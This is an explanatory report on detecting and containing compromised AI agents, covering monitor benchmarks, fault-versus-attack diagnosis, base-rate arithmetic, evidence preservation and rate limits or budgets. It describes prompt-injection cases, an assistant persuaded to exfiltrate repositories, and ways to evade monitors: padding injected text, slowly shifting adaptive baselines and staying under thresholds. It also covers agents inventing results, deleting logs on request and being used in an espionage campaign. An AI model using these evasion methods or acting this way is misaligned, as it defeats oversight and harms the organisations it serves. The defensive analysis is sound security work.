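High scores on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *DriftNet* (2026), which labels every step of a run from its content, reports an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.983 on AgentDrift. But Abbasi and colleagues found that the text "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of benign traces in the AgentDrift training data and only 5 per cent of attacked ones. Their reimplementation of DriftNet's design scored an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.481 on AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing.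 Every other detector they trained on AgentDrift failed in the same way.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, was the method that did carry over. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set, and it needed no training on either benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.934, though Meta had itself evaluated the monitor on that benchmark. On AgentDrift, the same judge flagged 31 per cent of healthy runs instead of 3.8 per cent.

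New tools also caused false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names at test time, the false-alarm rate of the detector that used tool order rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. This supports keeping a separate baseline for each set of tools and rechecking every threshold when the set changes.

None of the three attack studies reports how well latency or token counts detect a compromised agent. The study that used these measures examined faults rather than attacks.

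### Compromises that leave performance unchanged

Better thresholds cannot help with a compromise that needs almost no extra work.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports a Mandiant test that shows the problem. The target was an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories. The testers persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the testers' account on GitHub, which was on the company's list of approved domains.

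Copying and pushing code is ordinary work for such an assistant, and one permitted call can transfer an entire repository. The files don't pass through the model, so a large repository needs no more tokens than a small one. The transfer would take some time and increase outgoing traffic, but so would a routine backup. Output quality would not fall, because the assistant would be doing what it had agreed to do. The transfer would be harmful because of who owned the destination account, which no performance metric records.

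Hirschberg (2026), in *How to Tell If Your AI Agent Has Been Compromised*, states the objection in its most general form, claiming that a compromised agent "degrades no performance". Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells security monitoring, and he offers no data. The attacks on cost and memory described earlier show that the claim is not true of every attack. It may well be right about data theft, where the intruder has good reason to let the agent keep working normally.

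An attacker who knows about the monitoring can also adapt to it. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto called this a mimicry attack. They studied an intrusion detector that looked for unusual sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, and showed that an attacker could pad an exploit with harmless calls until the sequence looked normal.

Abbasi and colleagues tried something similar on agent traces. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tended to have shorter tool results, and several detectors relied on that. An attacker who plants instructions in a tool result also controls its length. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted text, the detector that used tool order went from catching 68 per cent of attacks to catching none. They did not check whether the padded instructions would still have fooled an agent. Only one of the eleven earlier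 evaluations they reviewed had tested attackers who adapt.

Staying under a resource threshold could be easier still, because the attacker only has to limit the extra resources used. With the CUSUM settings above, a side task that adds 8 per cent to every run's tokens would raise an alarm after about 140 runs on average. An attacker who needs only 20 runs would probably finish before then, and one who needs a single run is unlikely to be detected by a method designed to find lasting shifts.

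Omissions leave even less of a trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an agent that leaves something out produces ordinary-looking text and tool use. If a reviewing agent follows injected instructions to skip one warning, the run may use slightly less compute than normal.

### When the baseline itself moves

Baselines need updating because models, tools and users change, which is why AWS recommends dynamic ones. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) compared fixed thresholds with thresholds that follow a moving average of several metrics. The moving thresholds cut the false alarm rate from 4.5 to 0.9 per cent and the time to detect simulated goal drift from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds.

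A patient attacker can exploit a baseline that updates. Suppose the baseline moves 5 per cent of the way towards each new score, and the attacker raises average token use by 0.01 standard deviations per run. The baseline then trails the agent by only 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 standard deviations. After 400 runs the agent uses about 3.2 times its original number of tokens, yet an average run still scores z = 0.2. A single-run threshold of z = 3 would probably have raised about one alarm, which an operator could easily dismiss.

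Keeping a fixed copy of the original baseline solves this part of the problem. The same average run scores 4.0 against that copy and sets off the alarm. But a fixed baseline goes out of date even when nobody has interfered. *ProbeID* (2026) tracked how a set of tools behaved over 77 days by sending them the same requests. A change in a tool's supply chain appeared as a single step that persisted. Changes on the service's side could remain constant, fluctuate within a band or move steadily further from the reference. Seven tools drifted. A change on the computer that took the measurements made another tool appear to change completely.

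Gradual drift from a fixed reference is a reason to re-examine a tool, as *ProbeID* recommends, but it does not prove that the tool is compromised. The operator can then approve a new reference instead of letting the software update it automatically.

Attackers may also falsify the measurements. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an attack in which false reports of success and failure lead a coding agent to prefer a malicious software library. The suggested checks include comparing the events a client sent with those the monitoring system received, and looking for a single source that supplies most of the data. Token counts can similarly be compared with the provider's bill.

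### What performance metrics add to a record of actions

Despite these objections, performance metrics add little expense, and operators don't have to rely on them alone. Most operators already collect latency and token counts to manage reliability and spending, so using them for security mainly adds the time people spend on alarms. Mandiant advises collecting token use together with calls between applications, access to sensitive assets and outgoing network traffic, according to Help Net Security. In the repository test, a record of access and destinations would have contained the evidence missing from the token count.

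Some evidence supports combining the two kinds of information. On AgentDrift, a simple classifier that used only which tools an agent had called, and how often, reached an AUROC of 0.777. A classifier that used only the shape of the run reached 0.830, and one that used both reached 0.879. But the shape features included the length of tool results, which an attacker can change and which probably reflects how the benchmark was made. When Abbasi and colleagues removed the length features and tested on unfamiliar kinds of task, the shape classifier's AUROC fell by between 0.11 and 0.22.

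Results were more modest on AgentDojo's recorded runs, where the number of tool calls alone separated compromised from clean runs with an AUROC of 0.675. All the shape features together reached 0.741, well below AlignmentCheck's 0.934. Even the shape features' scores may be partly due to the mix of models, since one model supplied 81 per cent of the compromised runs.

These measures describe a run's length and structure, so they are only stand-ins for time and tokens. A direct test of the reply would be to add latency and token use as inputs to a monitor such as AlignmentCheck and count how many more attacks it catches at the same false-alarm rate. The evidence so far is good for attacks that consume resources and indirect for other compromises.

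AlignmentCheck costs more than a performance metric because it needs a model call for every step, so an operator might use it only on runs that the metric has flagged. If an agent then copied a repository in one ordinary call, the metric would not flag the run, and AlignmentCheck, the more capable monitor, would never check it. It would be safer to check every action with serious consequences, such as a push to an account outside the company, and to use the performance metrics to choose which of the remaining runs to examine more closely.

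## Telling a compromise from an ordinary fault

An alarm shows that a run was unusual, but not whether an attacker was involved. First guesses have been wrong in both directions. In the LiteLLM case, a coding agent mistook malware for a runaway loop, and the team that trained ROME mistook its own model's behaviour for a conventional security incident.

### Expensive faults without an attacker

One of the most expensive faults on record comes from the September 2026 edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). According to Help Net Security, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and sent over 15,000 expensive API requests in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a secondary account, adds that the agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in a financial-services company's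 ledger. It came across a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then kept trying to correct the record.

The bill from a loop looks much like the bill from a theft. The accounting agent made at least four calls per second at about $3.30 each. The thief who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made at least 17 per second at up to $2 each. Both rates are far too high to be ordinary variation between runs, but they don't help distinguish a loop from a theft.

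In the March 2026 edition of the same report, Mandiant advised security teams to watch for sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may indicate prompt injection or attempted denial of service. The advice is reasonable, but an agent that rereads a growing prompt each time it retries one small correction would produce the same spike.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar pair of cases. A three-person agency that normally paid Amazon's cloud service $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers took access keys from one of its servers and used them to call Claude models. The second case happened without an attacker. An operator gave an agent full access to a cloud account and told it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each for a job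 that, by community estimates, a $5-a-month server could have done. It then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, which duplicated the machines. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30.

Those machines were as large as the ones an intruder started in the stolen-token case that Mandiant investigated, so the size of an unexpected machine is poor evidence of who started it.

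Faults like these seem to be common among the incidents that people report. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study from the security vendor Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and verified 344 as relevant to companies. In 188 of the 344 (55 per cent), an AI system did the damage with no attacker involved. The other 156 were not necessarily attacks. Some of the study's counts are inconsistent (the text lists 19 cases of financial harm and the chart 10), and the collection over-represents incidents dramatic enough to make the news. The study supports taking faults seriously as an explanation, but it cannot show what share of an operator's own alarms come from faults.

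### When the provider is at fault

Quality can also drop because of a fault at the model provider, where the operator can see very little. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such faults, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). The table lists the six causes.

| Cause | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for longer prompts | 5 August 2025 until a fix that began on 4 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
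| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug in the choice of the next token | Late August to 4 September 2025 (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Shorter waits, but less capable answers |
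| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

Several of these symptoms could be mistaken for tampering. A Thai word in the middle of an English answer looks like a result of injected text, and an agent that forgets why it made an edit looks as if its memory has been damaged. The bug that discarded reasoning also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Those users saw quality fall and consumption rise together, as happened in the heaviest Clawdrain attack on Claude.

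With the compiler bug that affected Anthropic, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Freund suspected that the XZ backdoor was designed to behave differently under observation. The compiler bug did so by accident, so a symptom that disappears under observation is only weak evidence of an attacker.

User complaints led to both investigations. In August 2025, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month, about three weeks after the first bug began. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In 2026, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the faults at first. Two unrelated experiments had masked the bug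 that discarded reasoning, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

A provider's status page is therefore a weak test. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status entry for the first set of bugs, reported on 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, that the company had identified the root causes. An operator who checked the page in mid-August would have found no notice of the problem, because the provider had not yet begun to investigate it.

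### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if compromises are rare. Suppose the base rate, the share of all runs that are compromised, is 1 in 10,000, and a detector flags 90 per cent of compromised runs and 1 per cent of healthy ones. In a million runs, it would flag 90 of the 100 compromised runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9 per cent, would point to a compromise.

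The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds after a sign = odds before × P(sign | compromised) / P(sign | healthy).

The alarm is 90 times as likely in a compromised run as in a healthy one, so it raises the odds of compromise from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. If the operator finds a second, independent sign that is 50 times as likely under compromise, the odds become about 50:111, a probability of about 31 per cent.

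The result depends heavily on the base rate, which operators rarely know.

| Compromised runs | Probability after the alarm | Probability after the second sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 4.3% |

An operator can at least avoid using the same base rate of compromise for every agent. An agent that reads public web pages and installs packages gives attackers more opportunities than one that reads only a company's own price list, so the same alarm deserves more attention when it comes from the first agent.

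Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through the problem for a small computer network. He assumed a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged about one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, that share would fall to 58 per cent. But if it caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless record in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2 per cent. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness much more than the share of intrusions it catches.

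He also worried that the people who answer the alarms would stop trusting them. No experiments on this existed for intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 99 per cent of the alarms in the agent example above are false.

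The jump from 0.9 to 31 per cent also requires the second sign to be independent of the first. High cost adds no evidence after high token use, because the tokens caused the cost. Other links are less obvious. Suppose half of compromised runs contact a new network destination, against 1 per cent of healthy runs, a ratio of 50. If the healthy runs that set off the alarm tend to be unfamiliar tasks, perhaps 10 per cent of them also contact a new destination. The ratio is then 5, and the probability after both signs is only about 4 per cent.

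Failing to find a sign usually changes the probability of compromise less than finding one does. In the same example, half of compromised runs contact no new destination, compared with 99 per cent of healthy runs. Finding none therefore only halves the probability, from 0.9 per cent to about 0.45 per cent.

### Timing and scale

Once an operator knows that something is wrong, they need to compare a compromise with an ordinary fault, not just with a healthy run. The useful signs are those that are much more likely under a compromise than under a fault.

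Website operators have faced this problem for decades. A flash crowd is a sudden surge of legitimate visitors, such as after a news report, and it can overload a site just as a denial-of-service attack can. In 2002 Jaeyeon Jung, Balachander Krishnamurthy and Michael Rabinovich compared records of both. They could not tell the two apart by total traffic, so they looked at where the traffic came from. Many visitors in a flash crowd came from groups of network addresses that had used the site before, whereas most of the attack traffic came from groups that were new to it. Unlike attacking machines, visitors in a flash crowd also sent fewer requests each as the site slowed down.

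The first test works fairly well for agents. If spending doubles, the operator can break the total down by user, key, network address and task, and see whether familiar users are doing more of their usual work. A stolen key makes a thief look like a familiar user, but the address may still be new. The second test works less well, because a faulty agent keeps making requests after a human visitor would have given up. The accounting agent kept making calls at high speed with no attacker involved.

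Timing is often the quickest thing to check. Hirschberg proposes treating a change in behaviour as probably harmless if it matches a deployment, such as a new model version or a new tool, and escalating it if it doesn't. He requires the match to be specific. A release that added a calendar tool explains new calendar calls but not new requests for customer records.

The rule helps an operator decide what to investigate first, but it is not a reliable way to determine the cause. The accounting agent's behaviour changed because it met a bad record, and by Churchill's account no deployment was involved. Providers also make changes that their customers cannot see. The worst of the routing problems in 2025 followed what Anthropic considered a routine change in how it distributed traffic. A compromise can also coincide with a deployment. The malicious version of LiteLLM reached its victims as a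 new release, so the timing of their symptoms matched a deployment. Even when a release explains the timing, the operator still has to check what was in it.

Timing can conclusively rule out a cause only if the symptom appeared before it, as with the out-of-memory error that McMahon's laptop logged before the LiteLLM upload.

It also helps to know who else has the problem. If many customers with different tools and data report the same loss of quality on the same day, an attack on one company's agent is an unlikely explanation. An attack on something they all share, such as a software package or a router, remains possible.

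A provider fault is still possible when only one agent is affected. The 2025 routing bug at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Even at the lower rate, a run of 50 model calls would have had a 33 per cent chance of at least one misrouted call if each had been misrouted independently. In practice, once a request reached a wrong server, the follow-up requests tended to go there too. This concentrated the damage in fewer conversations, so one user could get repeated bad responses while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

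### Destinations, packages and credentials

A fault can make an agent slow, forgetful or expensive to run, but it seldom makes the agent contact an unfamiliar server. A new network destination is therefore stronger evidence of a compromise than a change in performance. The usual innocent explanation is a new tool, which should appear in the deployment record.

Operators should check the exact address, because attackers choose names that look legitimate. Help Net Security describes an intruder who registered a domain that resembled one of the victim's internal machines and used it to send the company's AI access to a resale service. The absence of a new destination is weak evidence against a compromise. In Mandiant's repository test, the stolen code went to GitHub, which the company had already approved.

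An operator can check packages and tool descriptions by comparing the running version with a saved copy or a saved hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if they do. Most differences are ordinary updates, but malice is more likely if the publisher has no record of the new version, as with the malicious LiteLLM release. A tool's name is not enough to identify it, because an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about as "squatting".

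An exact match shows that the item hasn't changed since the operator saved it, but a package could have been malicious from the start, or a remote tool server could have kept the same description and started returning different messages.

Unexplained use of a credential is probably the best single sign that it was stolen. The operator can check for it by comparing the provider's record of calls with the agents' traces. A looping agent's calls would normally appear in both, so a loop alone cannot explain thousands of calls that only the provider recorded. Other innocent explanations are possible, such as a colleague's script that uses the same key or a gap in the traces.

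Billing data arrives too late for this comparison. According to InfoQ, a cost may take up to a day to appear there, while Amazon's event log can record a call to a model within minutes. The log can also show which model was called. The agency that received the $14,000 charge had designed its chatbot to use Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap model, for less than $100, so any call to a more expensive model would have stood out in the log before the bill arrived.

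If every call matches a trace, the key is less likely to have been stolen, but this doesn't make misuse of the agent any less likely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker who sends carefully written requests to a procurement agent with excessive privileges. The agent approves payments under its own identity, so the audit log looks legitimate. Account names can also mislead. In one of the cases from Help Net Security, an intruder disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills, which someone investigating high costs might easily have overlooked.

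Hirschberg suggests looking for a chain that links such findings. For example, an agent reads a document, then queries a table it has never used, then sends the result to a new address, all under one identity and in a plausible order. The chain is much stronger evidence than any of its parts. However, he goes too far in claiming that an isolated event is not an attack. The rest of the chain may be missing because nobody recorded it, as happens when a tool operates outside the monitoring boundary.

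### Running a clean copy on the same input

The most informative experiment is often to give the same input to a copy of the agent with known-good software, a memory snapshot from before the trouble began and fresh credentials. The copy needs to run in isolation, with no access to real data, in case the input is hostile.

If the clean copy reproduces the problem, the cause is probably in the input or in something both copies share, such as the model provider. Tampering with the original agent's packages or memory is then less likely, but the input could still be malicious. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes how Forcepoint's poisoned source led a research agent with no effective limits to make 500 tool calls. A clean copy of that agent would probably have followed the same list of fake topics. The corrupted null value might also have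 trapped a clean copy of the accounting agent. In either case, someone has to read the input to find out whether an attacker wrote it.

If the clean copy works normally, the cause is more likely in the original agent's memory, packages, configuration or session. Tampering could explain this, but so could Anthropic's bug that discarded reasoning. That bug began only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a fresh copy would have worked normally and might have convinced an operator that someone had tampered with the original.

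Chance is the other difficulty. If a fault affects a share q of requests at random, the probability that k test requests all miss it is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

If a fault affects 16 per cent of requests, 18 requests give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, but at 0.8 per cent it takes about 370. A single good answer from a clean copy is therefore almost no evidence that the copy lacks a fault that rare.

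When repeated tests show a difference, the operator can narrow down the cause by changing one part at a time. They can test the memory by restoring the old version while keeping the new packages, or test the route by sending the same prompt directly to the provider, without a reseller or router. Each swap takes a few runs and can rule out a group of explanations.

### How much evidence is enough to act

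An operator rarely has time to reach certainty, and doesn't need it for every kind of response. Let p be the probability of a compromise, C_false the cost of acting when there is none, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false and waiting has an expected cost of p·C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

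Suppose a missed compromise costs $50,000. A $50 pause is then worthwhile if the probability of a compromise is above about 0.1 per cent, and a $5,000 investigation is worthwhile if it is above about 9 per cent.

With the earlier figures, a run that has set off one alarm has a 0.9 per cent chance of being compromised, which justifies a pause but not a full investigation. During the pause, somebody can check the deployment record, the network destinations and the credential log. If they find the second sign, the probability rises to 31 per cent, which justifies a full investigation. If they find nothing, the operator can let the run continue. It is easier to accept that 99 per cent of alarms are false when the first response is automatic and takes little effort, because fewer people learn from experience that the alarm is usually wrong.

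The formula is correct only if acting prevents the whole loss. If an investigation would prevent only half of it, C_miss is effectively $25,000 and the threshold for investigating rises to about 17 per cent. If a key is stolen, pausing the agent may prevent none of the loss, because the thief's calls don't pass through the agent, so the operator has to revoke the key.

The harm from a false alarm also varies more than the example suggests. Pausing a research assistant for ten minutes is a small inconvenience, but stopping an accounting agent halfway through a set of transactions could leave inconsistent records that somebody would have to repair.

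A pause can save money even if there is no attacker. The accounting agent was spending more than $800 a minute, so ten minutes of debate about the cause would have cost over $8,000. For the decision to pause, p should therefore include the chance of an expensive fault. The distinction between fault and compromise matters more after the pause, since a corrupted null value is little reason to replace every password and notify customers.

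### Save the evidence before restarting

Restarting a slow agent often works because it may clear a full context window, end a stuck process or close a bad session. But a restart can also destroy the only record of what went wrong. Anthropic's bug persisted for the rest of the affected process, so restarting would have removed the symptom and left the user unable to tell whether the cause was a fault or an intruder. Poisoned instructions that exist only in the current context would disappear too. McMahon lost most of the diagnostic data on the LiteLLM attack when he shut down his laptop, and the malware ran again when he reopened Cursor.

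It is usually better to suspend the agent and cut its network access than to switch it off. This limits further damage while keeping the contents of memory. The operator can then copy the evidence, starting with whatever would disappear first:

- the running processes, open network connections and contents of working memory
- the full prompt, including tool results and the tool descriptions as the agent received them
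- the agent's stored memory, configuration and list of installed packages
- the traces, the provider's request records and the logs of credential use

Suspension has risks too, since it may interrupt a transaction or alert an intruder. If an intruder is already using a stolen credential, the operator should revoke it at once, because the provider's logs will normally survive.

Logs need protection from the agent. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because it has permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records before it is carried out. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that an investigator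 can check an agent's report of its actions against records the agent did not write.

The agencies also recommend having a way to return an agent to a known-good version. A rollback overwrites the suspect version, so that version has to be copied first. Restarting the agent is then a useful test. If the symptom returns with the old memory but not with a clean snapshot, the cause is probably in the memory, though an attacker didn't necessarily put it there.

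An operator has reason to keep bad outputs even when fairly sure that the provider is at fault. Anthropic's privacy controls limit its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback, which made the 2025 bugs harder to reproduce. Examples from users helped isolate the bugs.

### When a fault leads to a compromise

A fault can also lead to a compromise, as in one scenario from the May 2026 guidance. A group of agents plans work, retrieves information and carries out tasks, handing jobs to each other and choosing tools with little checking. A small flaw in how the software coordinates them makes them plan the same work repeatedly and pass on unclear subtasks. Tool calls and messages increase until the system runs short of resources.

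Some operations then fail, and the agents invent the missing results, which other agents accept as true. While the system is degraded, one agent selects a third-party tool that is malicious or misconfigured. If the tool is malicious, it sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises a second agent. Because the agents trust each other's messages, false information spreads and the attacker reaches sensitive documents.

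The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies give no real case or estimate of how often it might happen. But the mechanism is plausible, and simple arithmetic shows why a loop could increase the risk. If each choice of a tool has a probability e of landing on a malicious one, the probability of at least one bad choice in n attempts is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at 1 in 100,000, the risk is 0.01 per cent over ten choices and about 1 per cent over 1,000. This assumes that the agents choose as carefully under strain as they normally do. If they become less careful, the risk is higher. If they keep calling the same safe tool, the risk may hardly rise.

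The coordination flaw would fully explain the original slowdown. Finding a fault that explains a symptom is ordinarily evidence against an attack, but here the flaw also created the conditions for one, so it would be a mistake to close the case. The high load would also make the compromise harder to see, since a few malicious calls would add little to thousands of pointless ones. After repairing the flaw, the investigator would still need to check which tools, destinations and credentials the agents used for the first time after the loop began.

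## How rate limits interrupt a run, and where they fail

The six agencies recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks, but a rate limit alone only slows a task down. The run ends when the software or a person stops waiting. To be sure that a run ends, an operator needs a budget, which caps the total steps, tokens, time or money that one run, user or key may use.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, which holds permits to make calls. These permits are called "tokens" but are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads and writes. According to AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway*, the operator of a gateway (a service that calls pass through on their way to a tool or model) sets the rate at which permits enter the bucket and the number it can hold. Each request uses one permit, according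 to Xebia's *AWS API Gateway throttling explained*.

If the bucket has capacity B and refill rate r, and it holds b permits when calls stop for a time t, it afterwards holds

min(B, b + r·t).

The table follows a bucket with B = 20 and r = 10 per minute.

| Time (min:sec) | What happens | Permits left |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The bucket is full | 20 |
| 0:00 | The agent makes 20 calls at once | 0 |
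| 0:01 | The gateway refuses the 21st call with the error "429 Too Many Requests" | less than 1 |
| 0:06 | A new permit is ready, and the repeated call passes | 0 |
| 0:06 to 1:00 | One call passes every six seconds | 0 after each call |
| 3:00 | The agent has made no calls for two minutes | 20 |

An agent that works in short bursts may never hit the limit, because the bucket refills while the agent is idle. The explainer site Unseel says this is why users tend to find the method fair.

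In a period T, an agent can make at most B + rT calls, because at most B permits are available at the start and at most rT more arrive during the period. With the settings above, that is 620 calls in an hour, whereas the looping accounting agent made more than 15,000. At that agent's average of about $3.30 per call, the first hour would have cost roughly $2,000 instead of $50,000.

But the loop would still have been running, and it would have reached 15,000 calls after 25 hours. If it had started on a Friday evening and nobody had looked until Monday morning, 63 hours later, it would have made 37,820 calls and cost about $125,000. People might also have taken longer to notice a slower loop, since it would have disrupted less. Churchill sensibly concludes that the company lacked a ceiling that stops the agent.

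A limit on the number of calls also ignores their size. Zhou and colleagues' malicious tool server needed only about six calls, so all of them would have passed this bucket without a wait. Even a single call can strain a tool. *Preventing multimodal cross domain resource abuse in MCP tools* (He, Yang and colleagues) gives the examples of a search with an excessively large radius and a request for extremely long videos.

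The usual answer is to require more permits for a more expensive call, which Unseel describes as a weighted bucket. If a permit covered 1,000 tokens, a 15,000-token call would need 15 permits. Six such calls would need 90, and the last couldn't start until about seven minutes after the first. That would slow the attack, but the operator would still pay for every call.

### Controls that end a run

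CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026), a short guide for programmers, includes sample code that stops a run after 40 steps or 120 seconds. Neither limit restricts cost very tightly. With a 5,000-token opening prompt and 1,000 new tokens per step, as in the earlier example, an agent would read 980,000 tokens in 40 steps and 5.45 million in 100, so 2.5 times as many steps allow more than five times as much reading. An agent can also run up costs within a time limit by starting many calls at once.

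A token budget comes closest to limiting the bill, but the software has to check it before each call. If it checks only afterwards, the last call can overshoot the budget. Even with a check beforehand, ten sub-agents that check the same balance at the same moment may all go ahead and together overshoot the budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that avoids this by reserving tokens in advance. The gateway counts the tokens in the prompt, adds the maximum the model may write in its answer, and reserves the total in one indivisible step. After the call, it returns any unused tokens to the budget.

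Reserving tokens for the longest possible answer before each call makes the limit firm, but it requires a larger budget than healthy work consumes. Suppose a run has 20,000 tokens left, its next prompt is 12,000 tokens long, and the answer may take up to 16,000. The gateway has to refuse the call because it could use 28,000 tokens, even if the answer would have taken 500.

Because billing data arrives late, a budget on money works better if the gateway calculates the cost from token counts as calls happen.

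Three other controls deal with growth that a budget may catch too late. The first is a concurrency cap, which limits how many calls can be in progress at once. If c calls can run at a time and each takes L seconds, at most c/L calls can finish per second, so a cap of five ten-second calls allows at most 1,800 an hour. The main benefit is that one agent cannot occupy all the processors or connections that others need.

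A recursion limit applies when an agent can create sub-tasks that create further sub-tasks. If each creates f more, the number of tasks down to depth d is

1 + f + f² + … + f^d.

With f = 5, this comes to 31 at depth 2 and 781 at depth 4. The limit does not restrict width, so an agent that receives a list of 500 topics can follow all of them at the first level.

A circuit breaker halts further calls once a failure or usage condition is met, until it is reset. For example, it might halt calls when more than 10 per cent of calls to a tool fail within 30 seconds. A breaker that counts only failures would probably miss the attack by Zhou and colleagues, in which the tool appears to be making progress, so it also needs conditions on usage. The guide *AI agent safety and reliability patterns* suggests watching how fast usage is growing, to catch an exponential loop before the total reaches a fixed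 limit.

Where an operator enforces these controls affects which attacks can get round them.

| Control | Usual place | What happens at the limit | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Gateway, model provider or tool | Calls wait or fail | A run that keeps going slowly |
| Budget per run | Agent framework or gateway | The run pauses or ends | Use of the key outside any run |
| Spending cap per key | Model provider | The provider refuses every call with that key | Harm that costs nothing at the provider |
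| Concurrency cap | Gateway, model provider or tool | Extra calls wait | A long series of single calls |
| Recursion limit | Agent framework | The agent cannot start deeper sub-tasks | A very long list at a permitted depth |
| Duplicate-call guard | Agent framework | The software blocks a repeated call | Calls that differ slightly each time |
| Circuit breaker | Agent framework or gateway | Calls stop until a reset | Trouble that meets none of its conditions |

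The agent framework, the software that runs the loop, is best placed to track steps and sub-tasks. But an intruder who controls the agent's machine may be able to change the framework's limits, so they should not be the only ones. A separate gateway is harder to tamper with, but it covers only the calls that pass through it. A thief who has copied the provider's key can call the provider directly, where only the provider's own cap applies. CodeReport Global points out that this cap also works when the application's controls have failed.

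None of these limits would have contained the LiteLLM malware, which multiplied processes on a laptop without calling a model. Containing it would have required an operating system limit on processes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A payment system, for example, should enforce the maximum payment itself.

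### What a limit does to malicious work

An automated intrusion depends on a high volume of requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign the company detected in September 2025. A group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. At the peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second.

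Anthropic first published the figure as thousands per second and corrected it the next day. The correction matters when setting a rate limit because almost any limit would stop thousands of requests per second, while a few per second is too fast for a person but ordinary for a group of busy agents.

An operation that needs 5,000 requests takes about 42 minutes at two per second, but more than eight hours through the bucket described above. If the defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing in each hour, slowing the operation raises their chance of catching it before it finishes from about 7 to 58 per cent. This assumes that the chance of detection grows with time, as when someone reviews a log each hour. If it depends on the number of requests instead, spreading them over a longer period doesn't raise it.

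The campaign offers some evidence that delay helps defenders, but only to a limited extent. Anthropic reports that each task looked legitimate on its own and that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. But the investigation then took ten days, during which the company banned accounts as it identified them. The group worked across sessions lasting several days, and its records let it resume after interruptions. An eight-hour delay would have been short by comparison. Anthropic does not say whether any rate limit slowed the group.

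GTG-1002 ran the agents itself, so victims' caps on their own agents would have had no effect. The model provider could limit the group's requests to the model, and the victims could limit requests to their databases and login systems.

When the attacker wants the victim's money or computing power, a cap limits the loss directly. If the stolen keys in the nearly $1 million theft had shared an enforced cap of $500 a day, the victim would have lost at most that much each day, even if no one had noticed.

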